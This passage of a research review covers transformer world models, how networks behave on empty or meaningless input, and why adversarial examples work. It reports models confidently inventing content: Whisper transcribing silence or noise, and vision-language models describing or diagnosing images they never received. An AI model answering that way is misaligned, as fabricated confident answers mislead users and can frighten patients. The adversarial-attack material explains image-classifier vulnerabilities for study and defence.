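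Liu and colleagues judged success by linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian model would generalise in a Newtonian way on a new task. Their evidence for ellipses comes from their own models with continuous coordinates, so it does not show that the original model fits ellipses.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that a world model need not be unique. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, and when a model has only one task, several internal theories may work equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, because ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion. Liu also suggests making some parts of a transformer focus on recent inputs. Strictly limiting context would be a poor general solution, since other tasks, such as generating video, require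 a long memory.

### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

Another reply is that the test itself is at fault. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and looked for the force in two ways. In unfamiliar solar systems, the predictions of a linear probe on the frozen pretrained model had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's internal signals for speed and distance but left those for mass intact.

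Internò and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data were too narrow because every star in them had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues say they drew a wider range of stars for the experiment that produced the five strange formulas. Narrow data may therefore explain only part of the failure.

The frozen model's physics was also incomplete. The best formula symbolic regression found for it was 0.1/r² plus sine terms. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. For Venus, the correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4. A correlation of 0.91 shows that the model contains a lot of information about the force, but many functions that decrease with distance would correlate well with an inverse-square law.

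Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model learned in pretraining. In a simulation of exploding stars, the pretrained networks predicted the gas poorly, and linear probes found almost no sign of the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.71, presumably because the network learned internal energy during fine-tuning.

The two groups partly measure different things. Internò and colleagues ask what information pretraining leaves in the model, while Vafa and colleagues ask how the model generalises when someone adapts it to a new task. A law that disappears during fine-tuning is of limited use for such adaptation. Both results could be correct if the orbit model contains an approximate signal for the force that fine-tuning does not use.

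### Reading a state and using it

Later work on Othello points to a similar compromise. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), linear probes recovered squares that affect the legal next moves more accurately than squares that don't. This agrees with Vafa and colleagues, but the probes still recovered the squares that don't affect legal moves better than chance.

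Rofin and colleagues explain this by separating the training signal into three sources. The first is the next move itself, which had no detectable effect on squares irrelevant to that move. The second is later moves, because a transformer can store information and use it afterwards. The third arises because the same weights process every move, so a calculation that is useful at one point in the game also happens at others. The second and third sources had a positive effect on the model's learning of the irrelevant squares, so it learned those too, though less robustly.

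In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on an Othello model could separate legal from illegal moves. The probes could also distinguish illegal moves that used an occupied square, failed to trap an opponent's disc or came out of turn. The researchers conclude that the model largely follows the rules.

A model that follows the rules in typical games can still have serious gaps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 models trained on game moves against opponents that searched for sequences the models would handle badly. Against most of the models, at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

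A linear probe can show that a model stores information, but it can't prove that the model uses that information correctly. This limit applies to the forces that Liu and Internò found as well as to Othello boards. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built an artificial model that stored the state of a simple balancing task perfectly but updated it with errors. As the errors grew, performance on the task got worse, but a probe could still read the state perfectly. They also found that some trained agents did well at their tasks despite inaccurate internal predictions of the environment, because other parts of the agent made up for the errors.

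More varied training, which Liu recommends, seems to help with only part of the problem. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models saw code numbers for the cities but not their coordinates. Models trained on several kinds of question developed internal maps that were more alike than those of models trained on one kind, even when the models being compared had no kind of question in common.

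Park then took a model that had learned all seven kinds of question and fine-tuned it to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the model learned about the new cities through questions about angles, it could also use them in the other kinds of question, but when it learned about them through questions about distances, it could use them only for distances. The model had an accurate map in both cases, but whether fine-tuning added the new cities to that map depended on the kind of question used.

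## What does a trained model make of input that contains nothing?

The orbit and Othello models in the previous section always received real orbits or real moves. Silence, a blank image or a prompt containing only a full stop gives a network almost no information about the right answer, but the network still computes an output. On strange images, classifiers and models that predict numbers often tend towards a cautious default. Systems that generate text more often produce fluent content, such as transcripts of nonexistent speech or descriptions of missing pictures.

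### The best answer without looking

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. The output that would then minimise its training loss is called the optimal constant solution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define it as

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss on one example. The inputs do not appear in the formula. The solution depends on what the network predicts and on the loss.

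| Prediction | Usual loss | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each class | Cross-entropy | Each class's share of the training labels |
| A number | Squared error | The average label |
| A number and its uncertainty | Gaussian log-likelihood | The average label, with the spread of all the labels |

With ten equally common classes, for example, the solution is a probability of 10 per cent for each.

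Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of photographs, faces, skin images and product reviews, then tested them on less familiar data, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' predictions usually came to the optimal constant solution. This pattern held for convolutional networks and a transformer, and for all three kinds of loss.

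Networks that predict their own uncertainty gave larger values on strange inputs. This suggests that a classifier's probabilities don't flatten merely because strange inputs make every output smaller. The evidence from text is weaker because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks are often less confident about their mistakes anyway.

### Why the input loses its influence

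Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and then adds constants called bias terms, which are unrelated to the other meanings of "bias". For example, a unit with weights 2 and 0 and a bias term of 0.5 turns the input (3, 0) into 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.5 = 6.5. The input (0, 3) is just as large but gives only 0.5, because the unit's weight in that direction is 0.

Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in trained image classifiers. Familiar images produced internal signals that lay mostly in the few directions that the later layers' weights respond to. Signals from unfamiliar images lay further outside those directions, so they shrank from layer to layer and the bias terms increasingly determined the output. The researchers also calculated the network's output for a zero signal at a late layer and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution.

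Their theory for simplified networks explains the shrinking better than it explains why the output approaches the optimal constant solution. It shows that training favours weights that respond to very few directions, particularly in deep and wide networks, and that the final bias term depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. The output therefore approaches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

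The fallback also has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which the next section covers. A network's estimates of people's ages from photographs moved towards the constant solution when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but away from it when they added specks of noise. The more specks they added, the higher the estimated ages were. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the specks served as evidence of age for this network, even though a person would see them as meaningless.

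### Confident errors far from the data

Many researchers expect networks to make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and there are good reasons for that too. Kang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hein and colleagues on why networks with ReLU units give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. The basic reason is that such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. If one multiplies an input by a growing factor t, the class scores eventually change in proportion to t. Suppose the scores of two classes grow as 2t and t. The probability of the first class is then

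1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

which is 73 per cent at t = 1 and 99.995 per cent at t = 10.

This is consistent with the fallback, because the two results concern different ways of being far from the data. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images, whose pixel values stay within a limited range. A measurement in a table may well be a million times larger than any in the training data, and the fallback gives little reassurance there. The fallback is also a trend in averages, so a model can still make confident errors on individual images.

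### Making the default a cautious one

Whether the constant solution is a safe default depends on what the network learns to predict. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with ten equally common classes and a program that can name a class or abstain. It receives a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network predicts the reward of each option, and the program takes the highest. A blind guess is worth

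0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so a network that falls back on average rewards abstains. The size of the penalty matters. If a wrong answer costs c, a guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9c, and abstaining is better only when c is more than 1/9.

An ordinary classifier lacks this protection because its training labels never include "abstain". Its constant solution gives each class a probability of 10 per cent and abstaining zero, so the program still picks whichever class is slightly ahead. On four image datasets, networks that predicted rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and received much more reward than ordinary classifiers did. Their performance was also fairly close to that of a policy calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves.

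### Transcripts of noise and silence

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its encoder turns sound into internal signals, and its decoder produces text one token at a time from those signals and the text it has already produced. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper often produces text anyway.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, collected 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, other noises and silence, removing any that might contain voices or music. Whisper large-v3 produced words or numbers for 40.3 per cent of the recordings. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others credited volunteers for subtitles, which suggests that the phrases come from video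 transcripts in Whisper's training data.

Other studies of the same version report much higher rates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives 86.9 per cent for a collection of 26,963 recordings. Much of the difference arises because Aparin and colleagues count every clip that would pass the filter in Whisper's software, whatever the decoder writes. The filter discards the text if Whisper estimates a high probability that the clip contains no speech and the decoder's confidence is low.

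The effect of the counting rule is clearest on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds each. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud et al., 2025) counts any non-empty transcript, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counts only text that remains after filtering.

| Study | What counts as an invention | Rate on UrbanSound8K |
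|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text that remains after filtering | 76.1% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Scores that pass the filter | 96.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any transcript that is not empty | 99.97% |

City sounds seem to be a hard case even under the most lenient rule, since the same rule gave 44.3 per cent on another set of everyday sounds. The rate also varies with clip length. When Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 recordings to change their length, Whisper invented text for 52.1 per cent of them at one second, 11.6 per cent at ten and 62.3 per cent at thirty. Length alone does not determine the rate, because ten-second clips in another of their tests gave about 40 per cent. Some recordings in Aparin and colleagues' collection may contain speech, but this probably has little effect, because removing the doubtful ones from one part of it lowered the rate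 only from 75.0 to 73.6 per cent.

A larger model is not necessarily safer. On the city sounds, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured 12.3 per cent for Whisper's small version and 76.1 per cent for large-v3.

### Repairs to Whisper and what they cost

An effective fix is to remove the noise before the audio reaches Whisper. Barański and colleagues added noise before and after recordings of speech, which raised the word error rate to 104.8 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 because every invented word counts as an error. Using a separate program to detect speech and remove everything else lowered the error rate to 8.0 per cent. Also deleting repeated text and phrases on a list of typical inventions lowered it to 6.5 per cent. The list has to leave out "thank you", the most common invention, because people often say it.

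Other repairs change Whisper itself. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, units that detect different relations between tokens. Wang and colleagues found that switching off three of them reduced inventions on the city sounds by three quarters. They then fine-tuned only these three on noise paired with empty transcripts. The rate of inventions fell to 15.5 per cent, while the word error rate on clear speech rose only from 2.12 to 2.19 per cent. When they fine-tuned the whole decoder this way, the inventions almost disappeared, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100 per cent. Every transcript in the fine-tuning data was empty, so a fully trainable decoder could learn to produce an empty transcript for any input.

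Aparin and colleagues adjusted the activations in Whisper's encoder as it ran, without changing the model's weights. This cut the hallucination rate on their collection of non-speech recordings from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent. English transcription became only slightly less accurate, but the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.3 to 59.9 per cent.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed the part of the decoder's signals that distinguishes noise for which Whisper invents text from noise for which it produces an empty transcript. They did this only when Whisper already assigned some probability to the absence of speech. On the city sounds, the rate of invented text fell from 76.1 to 2.7 per cent. However, Whisper had previously kept nearly all clear speech recordings, and it now discarded 2.9 per cent of them. Applying the change to every recording lowered the rate of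 invented text to 0.9 per cent but raised the share of clear speech discarded to 10.5 per cent.

### Descriptions of pictures nobody supplied

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show a similar failure. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without any sign of doubt. The paper's Phantom-0 test has 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, but supplies no images. One question is what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage answers more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that evaluators often add, the rate was 90 to 100 per cent for most models.

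The invented images tend to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose each of five kinds of medical image 200 times, again without supplying an image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and some of the most common were urgent, such as heart attack and melanoma. If an upload fails, a user could therefore get a frightening diagnosis instead of an error message.

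A mirage can also be right, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy, on average. This figure includes lucky guesses. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, for example, GPT-5.1 scored about 44 per cent without images and 61.5 per cent with them, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20 per cent expected from random guessing from both scores lowers that to 57 per cent.

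The average also hides differences between models. The paper's counts of correct answers imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47 to 55 per cent of its accuracy without images on three of the benchmarks. On two of these, images more than doubled its accuracy, although the paper says this never happened.

The clearest evidence that text can be enough to score well on an image benchmark comes from a small language model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

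### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 this instruction, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On one of them, the model did better without the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model answering as if an image were present can use hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. They may be right, but the instruction to guess may also have made the model more cautious or led it to reason less. In either case, the usual check underestimates how many questions a model can answer without the image.

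Asking about the image first is a better safeguard. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four kinds of image: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from a different field. It reports mirages as a share of all inputs, including the right images, so the highest possible value is 75 per cent. The table converts these figures to shares of the black and wrong images only.

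| Model | Ordinary question | Model first classifies the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The model versions are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead. The figures for ordinary questions are probably too high, because the automatic judge checked only for signs of doubt in the answer and so counted an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. Several weaker models improved much less when they had to classify the image first, and one rejected almost everything.

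### Training a model to decline

A training method from October 2026 tries to remove the cause. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. The lowest possible loss without the image exceeds the lowest possible loss with it by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, and H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If both answers are equally common, ignoring the image costs one bit per question. If nine answers in ten are "yes", it costs only 0.47 bits. The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on what the model does with them.

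The method first trains the connection between the image and the language model to match questions with the right images. It then fine-tunes the language model on each question four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model should decline to answer in the last three cases. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged over four training runs.

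| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage on a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage on an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage on a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declines although the image is right | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The resulting rate of false abstentions ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent across the four runs and reached 44.3 per cent in one run with another model. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. Mirages fell for all ten open models in the main test, but a wrong X-ray remained hard to tell from the right one.

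The researchers also varied the examples in the second stage. Fine-tuning only on the right images raised the overall mirage rate from 45 to 96 per cent. Adding black images stopped mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images stayed above 90 per cent. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not help either. To decline when evidence is missing, the model apparently needs examples of each way it can be missing.

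### What language models write from almost nothing

A language model can also receive a prompt that sets no task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models 36 such prompts, including "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Some were only punctuation. The researchers collected 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each model. Most of the texts were coherent, and the topics differed by model family.

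- OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of their texts and mathematics in 24.6 per cent, often at an advanced level.
- Meta's Llama models most often wrote fiction and other literary text (9.1 per cent), followed by psychology and philosophy.
- DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6 per cent of their texts, compared with less than 0.05 per cent for GPT-OSS.
- Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

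Kwon and Zou suggest that the exam questions reflect Qwen's training data, but the developers do not publish enough about those data to check this. The differences between models are hard to explain by size alone, because the GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion weights wrote about nearly the same mix of topics. The topics are also a poor guide to ability. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law, yet it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

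In 6.8 per cent of the texts, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. The share ranged from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. Some of the repeated phrases contained links to personal social media accounts. Many of the links did not work, but one text from a Llama model had links to real accounts.

These results depend on omitting the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. When Kwon and Zou put the same prompts inside a template, the models often briefly asked what the user wanted. For "Let's think step by step.", a typical reply asked what the user would like to think through. Developers train chat models to find out what a user intends, and the template evidently triggers this behavior.

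What models write without a set topic may also be related to the tasks they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, to write about anything they wanted, then created questions that would lead to similar texts. When the models had to choose which of two questions to answer, nearly all preferred these questions to every category of question written by people. Writing quality may explain part of this preference, because the models also favoured well-written questions in general.

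### Can one account cover both findings?

A vague default and an invented transcript look like opposites, but both may be the best answer a model can give without using its input. This is an inference from separate results, and none of these studies tests it directly. A text generator learns to minimise

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the input and yₜ is the token at position t. If x is of no use, the best prediction is p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which says how texts in the training data usually continue. Picking tokens from these probabilities does not give a blurred average of all texts. It gives one typical text.

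The contrast then comes mostly from how the two kinds of system present their answers. A classifier that gives ten classes 10 per cent each looks uncertain because it shows all ten numbers. If it drew one class at random and printed only the name, it would look as sure as a model describing a picture that does not exist. In most of these tests, Whisper output the most probable token at every step, which would favour stock phrases such as "thank you".

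Without an image, a vision-language model still has the question, so its best answer is a typical answer to that question. Ahmed and colleagues instead describe the model as, in effect, averaging its answers over the images that the question makes likely. But if those images are weighted by their frequency in the training data, the average equals the answer of a model that ignores images. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the model forms an internal substitute for the image. Both accounts can also explain the alarming diagnoses, because diseased organs are much more common in medical image collections than in the general population.

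The account also fits cases in which the default is silence or a refusal. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues ran another recogniser, Conformer-CTC, on the city sounds, and it wrote text for only 13.5 per cent of them. This type of recogniser labels each short stretch of sound with either a piece of text or a "blank". Blanks are usually the most common label, so the best blind guess is to write nothing. The two recognisers also had different training data, which could explain some of the difference.

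Other results fit less well. What Whisper invents depends partly on the sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that it transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog". The fading signals that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers may not occur in text generators. Aparin and colleagues used the encoder's signals to predict, much better than chance, which recordings without speech would pass Whisper's filter. Some noises therefore seem to push Whisper towards writing text, much as the specks on the photographs pushed the age estimates upwards.

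## Do adversarial inputs exploit features the model really learned?

Random specks on a photograph can raise a model's age estimate. An opponent can search for such changes deliberately, and in images very small ones are enough. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change that a person would hardly notice but that makes a model give a wrong answer. Many of these changes exploit real patterns that the model learned from its data. How easy a network is to attack also depends on how it stores its features and which solutions training tends to find.

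### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. An attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by 0.01. All of these changes push the score in the same direction, so the total shift is

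10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100.

If half the weights are positive and the pixels are random, most images have scores within about 30 points of zero, so a shift of 100 reverses nearly every answer. If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by the same amount, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 1. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack.

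To attack a deep network, an attacker can work out which way to change each pixel with the same kind of calculation that gradient descent uses for each weight. Most of the image studies below used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. Researchers often state this limit per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255, so the change of 0.01 in the example is about two and a half levels.

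This arithmetic explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that make this possible or why a change calculated for one network often fools another.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

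E[y · f(x)]

is clearly above zero, which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful when

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)]

is also above zero, where δ ranges over all the changes that the attacker may make. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but fails this second test.

Suppose each of 10,000 inputs equals 0.02 times the label, which is +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single input matches the label only 50.8 per cent of the time, but the sign of their sum matches it 97.7 per cent of the time. An attacker can reduce that to 2.3 per cent by moving every input 0.04 against the label, a change too small to notice among the noise. A learner that maximises accuracy on ordinary data will still use the sum, because it predicts the label very well there.

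To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
2. They changed the image slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

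In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they chose it based on the original class so that, for example, every dog became a "cat".

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

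The fixed version is the stricter test because, in the random version, a little information about visible features can leak into the altered images, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In the fixed version, a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible features would call every dog in the test a cat. The network trained on these images scored 43.7 per cent, where guessing gives 10, so its accuracy must come from patterns in the tiny changes.

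"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features should fool both. The researchers trained five architectures on the altered images with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network.

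In a further experiment, they tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, and adjusted images until they contained mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the classifier's accuracy was only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network with adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

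### Attacks that work on only one network

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features explain every attack. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

To tell the two kinds apart, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They then take the difference between the copies' average outputs for the original and altered images, and divide it by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies also treat the altered image as belonging to a different class, so the attack has probably changed features that all of them learned. A result near 0 suggests a bug in the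 attacked network.

The copies may disagree for other reasons. The 100 copies of BERT in the first section learned different strategies from the same data. This measure would count a real feature as a bug if only one copy had learned it. Crawford and colleagues accept that their method may fail where training runs vary a lot.

A second test supports the distinction. The researchers applied the small random rotations, crops and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Ordinary attacks survived these changes 95.1 per cent of the time. Attacks designed not to transfer survived only 3.9 per cent of the time, and the network usually returned to the correct answer.

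Weak attacks on ordinary networks often exploited bugs. Above a certain strength, most attacks changed shared features instead. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well but also failed once the attack was strong enough to alter predictive features, at about 32 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. A training method that looks for flat regions of the loss protected mainly against bugs.

### Features that share the same space

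A second explanation looks at how a network stores features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when only a few features are active at once, but the features interfere with one another. If the layer's signal h is the sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by an activation aᵢ, then reading out feature j gives

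vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

when every direction has length 1. The first term is the feature's own activation and the rest is interference. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, in combinations that natural images rarely produce. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to its reading.

Suppose a network must identify which of four classes has the most evidence, but has only two hidden units. It might store classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions on one axis, and classes 2 and 4 as opposite directions on the other. Each class's score is then its own evidence minus the evidence for the class opposite it.

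| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original score | **0.8** | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Score after the attack | 0.7 | **0.8** | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The attacker has changed only the evidence for classes 3 and 4. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs "class 2". With four hidden units, each class could have its own direction, and the attacker could then get that output only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1.

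Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger versions of this task. They proved that the most efficient way to turn class j into class k is to change the inputs in proportion to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W_e contains the weights that lead into the hidden layer and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. In the example, this means changing all four inputs by the same amount, two up and two down, so half of the effect comes from irrelevant classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed in nearly the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any strength tested.

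Results from these networks suggest that attacks can also transfer because separately trained networks arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the arrangements differed and attacks transferred only 5 per cent of the time. When correlations in the inputs determined the order of all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time.

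### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition affects robustness, and vice versa. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to store more of them in superposition and made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network they examined as in the adversarially trained one.

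Besides the amount of superposition, the arrangement of the features probably affects how vulnerable a network is. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, and networks with adversarial training were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

Nobody knows the full list of features in ResNet-18, a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild the classifier's internal signals from a few active features at a time. An autoencoder should do this less accurately when superposition is greater. The autoencoders rebuilt the signals more accurately for versions of ResNet-18 with stronger adversarial training. Attacked images also activated more features than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the average number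 of active features rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, although a simpler one-step attack hardly changed it.

This evidence shows that adversarial training changes how a real network represents images, probably by reducing superposition. It does not show that superposition made the network vulnerable, because Gorton and Lewis could not alter superposition directly in ResNet-18. Adversarial training may lead a network to drop its non-robust features, which would leave it fewer features to store and reduce superposition as a side effect. The extra active features are also ambiguous evidence, because an attack that added many predictive patterns of another class would activate more features too.

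Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention in real classifiers by narrowing the layer just before the output of a vision transformer. They checked whether overlap between the class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. The signals went from occupying 29 dimensions to about 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

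Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the higher-dimensional versions of these networks, though features may still interfere in earlier layers. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3 per cent for the ten-dimensional one. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

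### Training can prefer a fragile solution

Training may not find a robust network even when one would fit the data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) for two-layer ReLU networks and data that form clusters in nearly perpendicular directions, with many clusters in each of two classes.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 100 tight clusters, with 50 clusters in each class. Every cluster centre lies 100 units from the origin, at right angles to all the others, so any two centres are about 141 units apart. A network can classify the clusters by giving each one its own hidden neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron inactive for all other clusters. An attacker then has to move an example about 71 units, halfway to a cluster of the other class, to get it misclassified.

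Another way is to use one hidden unit for each class, pointing in the average direction of that class's 50 clusters. This network also classifies every centre correctly, but an attacker needs to move an example a distance of only 10. The attacker moves the example slightly away from every cluster in the correct class and towards every cluster in the wrong one, and these small moves add up as in the first example.

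Training favours the fragile solution for a reason related to the max-margin result in the second section. For a linear classifier, a wide margin should help against attacks. The corresponding problem for a two-layer network is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct class, but small weights do not guarantee a wide margin in this case. In the example, half the sum of the squared weights and thresholds is about 100 for the network with a unit for each cluster and about 0.14 for the averaging network.

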